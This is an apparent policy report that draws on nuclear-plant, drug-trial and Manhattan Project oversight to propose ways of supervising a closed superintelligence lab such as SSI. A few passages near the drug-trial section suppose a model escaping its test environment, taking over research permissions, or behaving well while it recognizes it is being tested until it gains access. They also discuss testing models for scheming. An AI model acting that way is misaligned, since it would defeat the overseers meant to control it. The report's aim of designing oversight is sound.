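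The judge also ruled that the EPA had to publish the results unless the president exempted the base. President Clinton granted an exemption on September 29, 1995, for anything that would disclose classified information, and renewed it in each of the next two years. In November 1998, the Supreme Court declined to hear the workers' appeal. The lawsuits brought a competent inspector onto the base but did not get the workers an official account of what they had breathed.

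Wallace Tashima, one of the three appeals judges, agreed with the outcome but objected to part of the reasoning. He pointed out that the waste law already let the president keep such information secret if the president renewed each exemption every year and reported it to Congress. The majority let a department head keep the same information out of court by claiming the privilege, without having to renew the claim or report it. Tashima had the better argument, at least on accountability, because his reading would have made one elected official answer for the secrecy every year, though it would not have helped the workers see the evidence.

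Trenga (2018), a federal judge who interviewed other judges about the state secrets privilege, found that experienced judges, particularly those familiar with national security cases, were more inclined to question the government closely.

### A lab that Congress does not fund

SSI is not known to receive federal money that Congress could cut. A committee could still ask Sutskever for a confidential briefing, which would be quick and might teach members a good deal about where the research is heading. But the company would choose what to show them, as Stimson did with Rayburn, and it would have less reason than Stimson to be forthcoming because it would not need an appropriation.

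A subpoena would give the committee more control. Congress can compel private companies to produce documents and testimony if it has a legislative purpose, and considering a law on superintelligence would surely be one. Trade secrecy would not automatically excuse a company from complying. The committee could hear the sensitive parts in a closed session, which would protect the company's methods from rivals as long as nobody leaked them.

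Subpoenas can be slow, however. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising website, over sex trafficking. Its chief executive refused to comply. The Senate voted 96–0 to go to court, and in August 2016 a judge ordered the company to hand over the documents. The subcommittee published its damning findings in January 2017, 15 months after the subpoena. An AI lab could train and replace several models in that time. A committee might also find it harder to get records or witnesses from SSI's office in Tel Aviv.

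The committee would also need people who could understand what it received. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. GAO has since built a science and technology team, but its right to demand records mostly depends on federal funding, so it would probably need a new law to audit SSI. A committee could instead hire a few AI researchers under nondisclosure agreements and bring them to the closed hearings. Without such help, members tend to have trouble evaluating secret programs, as Rockefeller's letter shows.

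Congress could also pass a law that applies before anything goes wrong. A useful starting point is section 119's rule that nobody may begin a special access program until 30 days after notifying the committees. A similar law could require a lab to give notice before it starts a very large training run or lets a new model work on the lab's own research. The notice would have to cover safety test results and any serious incidents, which section 119 does not require, and it should go to more than 12 people.

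Notice alone would not stop a dangerous project. The committees cannot veto a special access program during the 30-day notice period, and their influence comes from the budget. A privately funded lab would need some other check, most obviously a license from an agency with technical staff and the power to refuse. Congress would then supervise the agency, and it has much more practice supervising agencies than judging AI models. It would have to avoid promoting the industry, as the Joint Committee habitually did.

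The courts might be more useful against a closed lab than they were at Groom Lake, because only the government can claim the state secrets privilege. A company can ask a judge to limit who sees its trade secrets, but the other side's lawyers and experts can usually still read them. This could change if the lab took on classified work. In *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992), families of sailors killed aboard the USS *Stark* sued the makers of the ship's missile defenses, and the court dismissed the case because the government said that a trial would expose military secrets. If the government became SSI's customer, Congress could cut that funding, but lawsuits by people harmed by the company's AI might be dismissed for the same reason.

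## An independent technical board with access to secrets: the US nuclear weapons plants

Members of Congress seldom have the staff to judge a secret technology. In 1988 Congress tried to solve this problem for nuclear weapons plants by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), a small agency whose engineers hold security clearances and inspect the plants. The board has access to secrets but makes its recommendations in public, and the secretary of energy must respond to them. For most of three decades the Department of Energy cooperated with the board. Since the start of 2025 the board has lost most of its members and much of its access.

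### Self-regulation at the weapons plants

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the Manhattan Project's plants in 1947. It set production targets, hired the companies that ran the plants, wrote their safety rules and decided which accidents to keep secret. It also had to both promote civilian nuclear power and license the reactors. Critics doubted that one agency could do both honestly, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the licensing of civilian reactors to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But the weapons plants got no outside regulator and ended up in the Department of Energy, which both ran and policed them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), the government shielded the plants from independent oversight to maximize production, and workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm.

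Outsiders discovered some of the damage. The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made plutonium cores for bombs. After a large fire there in May 1969, the radiochemist Edward Martell tested soil outside the plant and found plutonium. The commission agreed that the plutonium was there but attributed most of it to drums of contaminated oil that had leaked for years. At Hanford, the public had to wait until 1986, when the Department of Energy released about 19,000 pages of records under pressure from residents and journalists. The records showed that the plant had put large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air in the 1940s.

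On June 6, 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the Rocky Flats plant, looking for evidence of illegal waste burning and dumping. In 1992 Rockwell International, the contractor that had run the plant, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, less than it had collected in bonuses for the work. Members of the grand jury also wanted to charge individuals, but the prosecutors refused. The plant stopped making plutonium parts in late 1989 and never resumed.

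So the agents could enforce criminal law at a secret plant, but they did so late. They needed evidence of a crime to get a warrant, and many dangerous practices are legal.

### How the board works

Congress had created the safety board nine months before the raid. According to a Library of Congress history used in GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), Congress acted because the Cold War was waning and because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had made legislators doubt that the department could keep its plants safe without outside oversight.

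The president appoints the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. In 2025 the board had a staff of about 110, roughly two-thirds of them in technical jobs, to cover about 100 facilities at ten sites. The board's resident inspectors at five of the sites watch daily operations and write weekly reports.

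The U.S. Code entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The secretary can refuse access only to a person who lacks the right clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties.

Inspectors with this much access can find specific problems and describe them in terms anyone can understand, without revealing how a weapon works. In fiscal year 2024 the board sent the department 20 letters about safety issues. One concerned a planned plutonium plant at Savannah River, South Carolina, whose designers assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before receiving any radiation. In its most recent formal recommendation, in January 2024, the board said that Los Alamos had not analyzed some accidents that could happen while moving radioactive material around the site, such as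 a truck going off a steep cliff.

The board also investigates workers' complaints. In October 2025 it sent the department the results of an investigation that began with allegations about quality checks at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. The board identified 19 possible improvements.

But the board cannot write regulations, fine anyone or close a plant. Its main power is the formal recommendation, for which the U.S. Code lays down a procedure:

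1. The board sends its recommendation to the secretary of energy and publishes it, and the public has 30 days to comment.
2. The secretary states in writing whether the department accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part.
3. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board can reaffirm or revise it. The secretary must then publish a final decision with reasons and send it to Congress.
4. The secretary gives the board a plan for carrying out whatever the department has accepted, within 90 days of the final decision under the U.S. Code (2023).

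Classified details stay out of the published versions. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, the president makes the decision instead.

### The tritium recommendation

A dispute over tritium at Savannah River tested this procedure. Workers there load the gas into small containers that go inside nuclear weapons. The board worried that a serious accident, such as a fire started by an earthquake, could give people working nearby significant doses of radiation, and in 2019 it recommended better protection. The department rejected the recommendation, arguing that its safeguards were adequate and that it was already making improvements. An older AllGov profile had reported that the department had never formally rejected a recommendation.

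The board kept asking about the problem, and in October 2023 it told the department to report every year on its safety upgrades at the tritium plant. The report due on April 4, 2026, had not arrived when the board wrote to Congress that July (DNFSB, 2026).

The department can also accept a recommendation and then fail to carry it out. DNFSB's *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020), published that March, concerned the department's basic nuclear safety rules. Nineteen months later, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm sent Congress the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy’s Final Decision and Reasoning* (2021), and the department made a plan with specific commitments. In the first half of 2026, it met none of the commitments that were due or overdue. A duty to answer is easier to enforce than a duty to act, because anyone can see whether the secretary has published a reply, while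 only an inspector can tell whether a plant has become safer.

### Order 140.1

In May 2018 the department tried to narrow the board's access through an internal rule, Order 140.1. The trade publication Exchange Monitor reported that the order put certain facilities off limits to inspectors. Department staff could talk to the board only after headquarters told them what to say.

DNFSB (2020) listed four objections to the order. It exempted some facilities because of their hazard category, counted only people beyond the site boundary as the public, let the department decide what the board could see, and withheld "deliberative" information, meaning drafts and internal advice. The definition of the public was especially important because an accident would usually hurt workers first. Under that definition, the board would have struggled to justify its tritium recommendation.

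Congress sided with the board in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, which limited the secretary's ability to refuse access and confirmed that the board could see deliberative information as long as it did not publish it. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) then found that the order had been inconsistent even with the original law. The department revised the order, and in 2022 it signed an agreement on access with the board.

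### A board with one member

The same defense act also weakened the board by preventing members from staying after their terms ended, except to preserve a quorum of three. Congress did this because reviewers in 2018 had found the members so divided that staff were losing confidence in them. But filling a seat can take more than a year, and the board has not had five members since 2017.

The chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two members. Thomas Summers's term ended that October, and he could not stay on to preserve the quorum because the board had already lost it. Patricia Lee was then the only member, with a term that runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). As of November 2026, the White House had not nominated enough people to restore the quorum.

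Without a quorum, the board cannot hold hearings or issue formal recommendations, and after a year it can essentially offer only nonbinding advice. The secretary could always reject a recommendation, so the main loss is that the secretary no longer has to reply to one in public. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to the staff, including the authority to require reports from the department (Exchange Monitor carried the announcement). Department officials told GAO in 2025 that the vacancies did not affect their day-to-day dealings with the board.

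In DNFSB (2026), a January report to Congress, Lee complained of delays but said that the secretary had not formally denied any request. On March 10, two senior department officials, James McConnell and Greg Sosson, sent weapons site managers new instructions. If managers thought a request might be outside the board's authority, they were to withhold the information and refer the matter to headquarters. They could also disregard any attempt by the board's staff to direct operations on the spot. McConnell and Sosson argued that the board is purely advisory, and that the president and secretary have their own duties to protect safety and the confidentiality of internal advice.

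McConnell and Sosson were right that the board cannot give orders and that the law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from its work. But they left out the sentence in the law that entitles the board to any weapons information it needs for the rest of its work, as DNFSB (2026) pointed out in an April letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. The board also objected that the department was again claiming the right to withhold drafts, a claim Congress had rejected in response to Order 140.1. According to the letter, some career officials had cited the board's lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering requests, though the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum.

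The dispute soon interfered with inspections. At Pantex, the board's engineers were reviewing the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives. A faulty tester could send electricity into a bomb. On March 11 the department suspended its help with the review while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction, and in July the board was still waiting for an answer. The department also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety requirements at Pantex, saying the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes."

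The board counted eight explicit refusals in the first half of 2026 and called its access problems the worst in its history. That summer it stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the department on how to review them for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The restrictions continued into the fall at the department's nuclear site in Nevada, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

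### A board for a closed lab

When all its seats were filled and the department cooperated, the board could see nearly everything that mattered at the plants, judge it, and tell Congress and the public. The evaluators OpenAI invited in can do much less, and OpenAI has no legal duty to answer them. But the board could not stop anything. The department's conduct in 2018 and 2026 suggests that managers may restrict even an adviser, though they arguably have less reason to hide things from one than from an agency that can fine them.

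A similar board for AI could also publish its conclusions and keep the evidence secret, but finding independent experts would be harder. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work for an AI company or might want to, while nuclear engineers can build careers in the Navy, at power companies or at universities. The board would have to pay well and limit how soon its staff could join a lab they had inspected. It could cover several labs to spread the cost, since a staff of 110 would be far too large for SSI alone.

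The board would also need a legal right to enter. Even at the weapons plants, private contractors have to admit inspectors only as far as their contracts with the Energy Department require, unless they consent to more. SSI has no known contract of this kind, so Congress would have to pass a law or SSI would have to agree. The law or agreement should let the board decide what it needs to see, and should explicitly include unfinished models, plans for training runs and internal safety reviews. The department has twice tried to withhold drafts, and a lab would probably try to withhold its unfinished work too.

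The company should not have the final say over what the board publishes. The Energy Department decides much of what stays secret at its own plants, so it influences what the public learns about them. A judge or another agency could settle disputes over what to remove as a trade secret, with a short deadline so that the company could not delay a warning indefinitely.

The chief executive should have to accept or reject each recommendation publicly, with reasons, and much faster than the 19 months the department spent on its safety rules. But a public answer would put less pressure on SSI, which needs no money from Congress, than on the energy secretary. If the company rejected a recommendation about a serious danger, the law could require it to pause the relevant work until a licensing agency had ruled.

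Congress should also let members stay until their successors take office, so that a president cannot disable the board by nominating nobody. A contract could provide most of these powers sooner than a law, but it would have to let the board sue to enforce them. Otherwise the company and its investors could agree to drop the arrangement as soon as the board made a finding they disliked.

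## Confidential regulation: drug development before a marketing application

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect and stop work on a drug in development, whereas the nuclear safety board could inspect secret work but not stop it. The FDA also keeps most of what it learns confidential. Drug companies resemble SSI more closely than weapons plants do, since they are private and want to hide their research from rivals. A company usually tests a drug on people for years before it files a marketing application, which asks the FDA for permission to sell the drug.

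### From the laboratory to the first volunteer

A company that discovers a promising compound doesn't have to tell the FDA. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* exempts drugs intended only for laboratory tests or research animals from its requirements, except for some shipping rules. Other laws cover animal welfare and laboratory safety, but the company can study the compound for years, or abandon it, without the FDA knowing it exists.

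Before giving the compound to a person, the company must file an investigational new drug application with the FDA, describing the proposed trial and the results of the animal tests. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. However, emergency research on patients who can't give consent needs the FDA's written authorization.

The FDA can delay or suspend a trial at any point by imposing a clinical hold. The grounds for stopping a first trial include an unreasonable risk of injury and too little information to assess the risk, so withholding information about risks can itself lead to a hold. An official can impose the hold by telephone and explain it in writing up to 30 days later. When critics called this too informal, the FDA answered in 1987 that its reviewers had little time to decide whether a trial should start or continue. The company can ask the agency to reconsider,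 but it can't proceed until the agency agrees.

An ethics committee must also approve the trial, and the doctors must obtain each volunteer's informed consent. The US government's secret radiation experiments on people often lacked this consent. The first trials, called phase 1, usually involve 20 to 80 people and mainly test safety. Later phases involve hundreds or thousands of people.

Large trials often have a data monitoring committee too. Its members are independent experts who review interim results that the company and the doctors usually can't see, and they can recommend stopping the trial early. *Data sharing among data monitoring committees and responsibilities to patients and science* (Chalmers, Altman and colleagues, 2013) points out that a committee may need unpublished results from other trials to protect the patients in its own.

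During the trial, the company has 15 days to report a reaction that is serious, unexpected and possibly due to the drug. The deadline is seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. The company must also report worrying results from animal tests and other studies, including studies it did not conduct. FDA staff can inspect and copy the trial records.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a safety report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. This is sensible because fear of lawsuits would otherwise give a drug company the same reason to keep quiet that the Army had with the Ratliffs.

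### What the public can find out

The FDA won't confirm that an application exists unless somebody has already made it public, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014). But under the matching rule for biological products, which CustomsMobile reproduces, volunteers who received an experimental product can get any adverse reaction report about their own case.

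Trial registration makes some of this information public, but late. A 2007 US law requires companies to list most drug trials on a public website within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They normally have to post results within a year of collecting the main data, though they can get up to two more years if the FDA hasn't yet approved the drug. The law doesn't cover phase 1 trials.

Voluntary publication doesn't make up for this confidentiality. *Inadequate Dissemination of Phase I Trials*, a study of French trials that ethics committees approved in 1994, found that researchers were more likely to finish phase 1 trials than later ones but far less likely to publish them. The public therefore learns less about phase 1 trials than about later ones, even though phase 1 is when doctors know the least about a drug.

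Rival companies can't learn from each other's unpublished failures, but the FDA sees all their files. It can put one company's trial on hold because of something that happened in another's, even if it can't share the details. A single overseer for several AI labs would have the same advantage.

### Fialuridine, 1993

Fialuridine was a drug for hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. In the spring of 1993, Jay Hoofnagle's team at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began giving it to 15 outpatients in a trial for the drug company Eli Lilly. The patients were to take one of two doses for 24 weeks, with no untreated group for comparison. In an earlier four-week trial, the drug had cleared detectable virus from the blood of 9 of 24 patients, at least temporarily, and had caused only mild side effects.

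The patients did well for about eight weeks. Then they developed nausea and cramps, and on June 25 one man who had already stopped taking the drug went into liver failure. Hoofnagle's team halted the trial the next day, but the drug continued to harm patients after they stopped taking it. Five of them died, and two others probably survived only because they got liver transplants.

The early signs were ambiguous. Damaged liver cells leak enzymes into the blood, so a rise in these enzymes is normally a warning. In hepatitis B, the enzymes can also rise when a treatment is working, because the immune system is destroying infected cells. The doctors in the earlier trials had seen such rises and taken them as evidence that the drug was working.

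The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) reports that some relevant evidence reached the doctors late or not at all. Three patients in one earlier trial had died within six months of taking the drug, but the investigators heard about only two. Lilly's study of 16 healthy volunteers, in March and April 1993, found raised liver enzymes in two. Neither had hepatitis B, so the raised enzymes couldn't have been a sign of recovery from it.

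Lilly also froze blood samples from that study until it had a more sensitive test, which was ready in mid-June. The older test had put the drug's half-life, the time the body takes to eliminate half of it, at one to four hours. The new one put the final stage of elimination at 28 to 30 hours. The difference is large for a drug that patients take every day:

share left after 24 hours = ½^(24 ÷ half-life)

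With a half-life of four hours, less than 2% of the drug is left after a day, but with a half-life of 28 hours, about 55% of the drug that has reached that slow stage remains when the patient takes the next dose, so it can build up.

Confidentiality explains little of this. Lilly was responsible for both studies, and the new test wasn't ready. The doctors had also discussed the most suspicious earlier death with the FDA and the ethics committee. They told patients about it in conversation, although the consent form didn't list death as a possible side effect.

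Government reviewers disagreed about whether anyone was at fault. The FDA sent the investigators and companies warning letters about reporting and protocol violations, which it believed had kept them from being more cautious. An NIH panel called the deaths "an unavoidable accident", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994). In a letter quoted in Pink Sheet's *Lilly/Oclassen's FIAU*, a congressman complained that two agencies of the same department had contradicted each other.

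The Institute of Medicine mostly sided with NIH and found no negligence. Its committee objected to the FDA assuming that the drug had caused every suspicious illness. It also compared the deaths in each trial with the number expected from the patients' existing diseases. Only the last trial stood out, and everyone who died in it died after the doctors had stopped it.

That is good evidence that counting deaths would not have helped. It is weaker evidence about the enzymes, which the doctors had a hopeful explanation for. The committee recommended an independent safety monitor for any trial in which a side effect could look like a cure, though it doubted that this would have saved the patients. The FDA proposed stricter reporting soon after the deaths. In 2010 it rewrote its reporting rule, which now requires companies to report even side effects that show up only in a comparison of treated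 patients with a control group.

### TGN1412, 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody designed to stimulate the immune system. On March 13, 2006, staff of the contract research company Parexel gave it to six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London, on behalf of the German company TeGenero. Two other men received a placebo. Parexel started the first infusion of the drug at 8:00 a.m. and the last at 9:00. Symptoms began one to two hours after the infusions.

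The drug had caused a cytokine storm, a flood of the chemicals that immune cells use to signal to each other. All six men were in critical care within 16 hours of their doses. They had multiorgan failure (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*), but all survived.

The UK medicines regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial knowing that this could happen. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the ethics committee received three immunologists' opinions. Only one discussed the trial's design, and it was on TeGenero's letterhead and described the risk as low. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the committee questioned the ten-minute gaps between infusions. Waiting two or three hours after the first man's infusion would probably have spared the other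 five.

The animal tests were misleading too. The volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated, but researchers later found that some of the monkeys' immune cells lack the molecule that TGN1412 binds to. The monkeys had also released small amounts of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution, according to the review *TGN1412*.

In this case secrecy did keep some useful evidence from the people who needed it. The physician Ben Goldacre describes a study from about ten years earlier, in which one person reacted badly to an antibody that bound the same molecule and two other molecules. The researcher never published it. Nobody can say whether it would have changed the regulator's mind, but an assessor would have wanted to see it.

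General figures on the risk of phase 1 trials were also hard to find. During the 1990s, a trade association of European phase 1 units had its members share reports of serious adverse events in confidence. They recorded 128 events in 65,205 volunteer entries, or about 1 in 500. The association disbanded in 2003, and its successor did not continue the exchange. Companies in the UK did not have to report such events from phase 1 trials to the regulator until May 2004.

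After the disaster, the volunteers' families at first could not get the trial protocol. The regulator released it on April 5 with parts of the scientific rationale blacked out, partly to protect commercial confidentiality, as the Royal Statistical Society recounts.

From May 2006 the UK regulator took outside expert advice before allowing similar trials. An inquiry led by the pharmacologist Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations. One was to give the first dose to a single person and wait (Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*). Another concerned information about unpublished trials (Applied Clinical Trials). European regulators issued their own guidance on first trials in people in 2007.

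### BIA 10-2474, 2016

The third disaster happened in Rennes, France, in January 2016. The Portuguese company Bial had developed BIA 10-2474 to block an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's cannabis-like substances. Another contract company, Biotrial, had given the drug to 84 healthy volunteers without serious harm. On January 6 it began giving six more volunteers 50 milligrams a day, two and a half times the highest daily dose in the earlier groups.

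One of them fell ill on the evening of January 10 and went to the hospital. The next morning, Biotrial gave the other five another dose without first finding out how he was. He died a week later. Four of the others developed neurological symptoms, and some had lasting damage.

French government inspectors criticized Biotrial for giving that dose and for not telling the remaining volunteers about the illness, which they needed to know to decide whether to continue. The inspectors also thought the company should have alerted the French medicines agency sooner than January 14. But the other volunteers' next dose was only hours away, so a reporting deadline measured in days could not have protected them, and they needed a rule that stopped the dosing automatically.

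The most important information that the volunteers lacked was therefore not a trade secret. Commercial confidentiality mattered more afterward, when the agency published the protocol on January 22 but withheld the fuller file on the animal tests. Other companies had tested drugs against the same enzyme without comparable harm, and outside scientists wanted to know what was different about this one. In 2017 a team led by researchers in the Netherlands reported that BIA 10-2474 also blocked several other enzymes that a similar drug from Pfizer did not. This may explain the injuries, though nobody has proved it.

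An expert committee for the French agency found that the trial's doses had gone far beyond the amount needed to block the target enzyme, and that the last increase was too steep. European regulators revised their guidance in 2017 to give more attention to maximum doses and stopping rules.

### When a lab's duties should begin

In all three cases the regulator knew about the trial before the first volunteer took the drug. A drug company comes under supervision long before it has anything to sell. This is the system's main attraction as a model for AI oversight, because a closed lab might never file the equivalent of a marketing application.

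The trigger for regulation is human exposure, which is easy to recognize. It also makes sense for most drugs, because a compound in a flask or a mouse rarely hurts anyone outside the laboratory. AI has no equally clear trigger, and companies can easily avoid setting off a badly chosen one. The blood-testing company Theranos, for instance, ran most of its tests under rules for in-house laboratories, which involved little FDA review.

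Recent AI laws show the difficulty. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main laws and one federal bill as they stood in January 2026.

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal deployment? | What a lab could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, if the company puts a system into service for its own use | An exemption for systems built and used only for scientific research |
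| California's SB 53 | Yes, with quarterly summaries and 15-day incident reports | No definition of "extensively", one of the terms that decide when internal use counts |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with quarterly summaries and 72-hour incident reports | The same missing definition |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Only on paper | Enforcement begins only when the company releases the system |

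Another gap in California's law matters especially for SSI. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, so a lab that sells nothing would be exempt even if it built the most capable system in the world.

A large training run is the easiest trigger to define, because the company has to plan it and reserve the computers. But regulators would have to set a threshold for computing power, and a lab with a more efficient training method could stay below it. SSI seems to be looking for such a method. Training a model is also more like making a compound than giving it to someone, at least while the model can't reach anything outside its own computers.

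Internal deployment is a closer match to human exposure, but it often has no clear start date. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can modify an internal system continuously, without the separate versions that customers expect. Staff might try a half-trained model on a small task, find it useful, and rely on it a month later. Internal deployment would also be too late a trigger in some cases, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during testing.

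Giving a model control over research is closest to what worries people about a superintelligence lab. This can also happen gradually, as employees check fewer of the model's suggestions. A regulator would need to define that control as specific permissions, such as permission to start a training run or change the training data of the model's successor without a person's approval. An inspector could check these permissions in the lab's access settings and logs.

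The best arrangement is probably to require both advance notice of large training runs, so the regulator knows which labs to watch, and permission before a lab connects a new model to the internet or lets it run research unsupervised. The regulator's silence shouldn't count as permission. The FDA requires written authorization when patients can't consent, and the people an escaped model might harm haven't consented either.

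### Permits for pathogens, chemicals and pesticides

Some industries come under supervision even earlier than drug companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025), a report from Apollo Research, looks for rules that apply to dangerous products before anyone sells them, including drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. It then focuses on three fields where, as with AI, harm could spread quickly and be hard to reverse.

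The strictest rules concern dangerous germs and toxins. A US laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it can possess the Ebola virus. It must also submit plans for security, biosafety and accidents, and the attorney general's office assesses the security risk. These duties apply whatever the purpose of the work, even if the laboratory never intends to sell anything.

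The rules for new chemicals are looser. A manufacturer can make small quantities for research without notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as long as it assesses the health risks and warns the people who may be exposed. To try the chemical with a few customers, it must first convince the EPA that the test won't pose an unreasonable risk. Its application must state the maximum amount it will make and number of people who may be exposed.

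Stix and colleagues write that testing a pesticide before sale requires an experimental use permit, which the EPA grants after considering earlier toxicity results. The rule is narrower than this suggests, because the EPA generally doesn't require a permit for laboratory tests or for field trials on ten acres or less.

These examples support the authors' basic point that governments regulate some products well before sale, but they are weaker precedents for regulating research itself. Only the pathogen rules reliably cover a laboratory doing small-scale work indoors, and the chemical rules leave such a laboratory to assess its own risks, much as SSI does now.

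### Tests for toxicity and tests for misalignment

The other difficulty is that no test for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is nearly as well established as the safety tests for pesticides. A pesticide company can feed its product to rats at several doses, using methods the EPA has accepted for decades, and both the company and the agency know roughly what a bad result looks like. If the law required an AI lab to show that its model was aligned, the regulator would have to either refuse every lab or accept evidence it couldn't properly evaluate.

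The drug trials weaken this contrast but do not remove it. Fialuridine and TGN1412 both passed the accepted animal tests. Drug regulators know that such tests can miss dangers, so they also limit the number of people exposed and increase the dose in steps. An AI lab could similarly give a new model a few permissions, check how it used them, and wait before adding more. If the lab set stopping criteria in advance, its staff would not have to decide whether to continue just before the next step, as Biotrial did on the morning of the next dose.

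Gradual exposure would still work less well for AI than for drugs, because a model that can recognize a test might behave well until it had the permissions it needed. Encouraging results would therefore be as ambiguous as the rising liver enzymes in the fialuridine trials.

The pathogen rules avoid part of the problem because a laboratory has to show that it can contain Ebola, not that the virus is harmless. A regulator could likewise ask whether an AI lab's model could escape its test environment, who could copy it, and how quickly staff could shut it down. Engineers can test these things now by attacking the lab's defenses, though a model better at hacking than they are might find a weakness they missed. The government knows which germs belong on its list mostly because they have already made people or animals ill, but it would have to decide which AI models to cover before they had hurt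 anyone.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test a model for scheming before using it internally, restrict who can use it, and share the test results with selected government agencies. These proposals are quick to adopt because they are addressed to companies, but an agency that receives results that companies share voluntarily lacks the FDA's power to order a halt.

A licensing agency could keep SSI's methods confidential, as the FDA does for drug companies, but it should probably not keep the risks confidential. People who might be harmed without volunteering have a stronger claim to the safety results than a company's rivals have to its methods. The FDA once proposed an exception to confidentiality for gene therapy and animal-to-human transplants, because these might spread infections beyond the patient. Companies would have had to publish their trial plans and safety data,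 according to BioCentury's *FDA proposes IND data disclosure*. The agency apparently never finalized the proposal, but the reasoning applies at least as well to an AI that could escape from a lab.

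## Objections from inside: petitions, resignations and whistleblowing

Outside overseers often depend on employees to tell them where to look. The nuclear safety board's investigation at Pantex, for example, began with allegations about quality checks. People who work in a secret program usually know more about it than any visitor, so they can hold it to account if their objections reach someone with the power to act.

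An objection's success depends largely on what it is about. Feynman's complaint at Oak Ridge was about safety, and he won because the Army needed Los Alamos to vouch for the plant. Other employees consider the work safe enough but object to its purpose or believe it breaks the law. Managers find objections to purpose the easiest to dismiss, and whistleblower laws mostly don't cover them.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

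By the spring of 1945, the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work on the bomb, and its scientists had time to think about how the government would use it. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, had joined the project on the condition that he could give a senior official his views on the bomb's use. In June he chaired a committee of seven that included the physicist Leo Szilard.

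The committee argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that countries would need to agree on controls. Franck and his colleagues proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of many nations.

Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Secretary of War Stimson. Compton left it with Stimson's office, with a note pointing out that the committee had not mentioned the lives that using the bomb might save. Historians have found no evidence that Stimson read the Franck Report. On June 16 a scientific panel consisting of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence told the government that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

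Szilard then tried a petition to the president. His first version, dated July 3, opposed using the bomb on Japanese cities more or less outright, but he softened it to attract more support. The final version, dated July 17, had 70 signatures, including his own. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and still refused to surrender, and to weigh the moral responsibility even then. At Los Alamos, Teller declined to circulate the petition after talking to Oppenheimer, who thought scientists should stay out of such decisions.

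Szilard had agreed to send the petition through official channels, so it passed from Compton to the Army and reached Groves on July 25. Groves kept it until August 1, then sent it to Stimson's office. By then the order to drop the bomb was a week old and Truman was still in Germany. As far as anyone knows, Truman never saw the petition. When Szilard wanted to publish it after the war, the Army classified it as secret.

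The signers may have been wrong about what would make Japan surrender. The Chicago scientists disagreed, and in a July poll of 150 of them, the most popular option was a military demonstration in Japan, an ambiguous phrase that could have included bombing a city. But the signers had followed the rules, which required their objections to go through the people who disagreed with them.

### Leaving without explaining

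Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up on building one, and he asked to leave. According to his 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, American security officers had a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, but he persuaded them that it was false. They let him go on the condition that he promise not to tell his colleagues why. He was to say that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

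Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. His colleagues had the same news, or could soon have had it, but he had promised not to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he couldn't ask whether it changed their minds too. He published his account forty years later and parts of it are hard to confirm, but there is no serious doubt that he left early and quietly.

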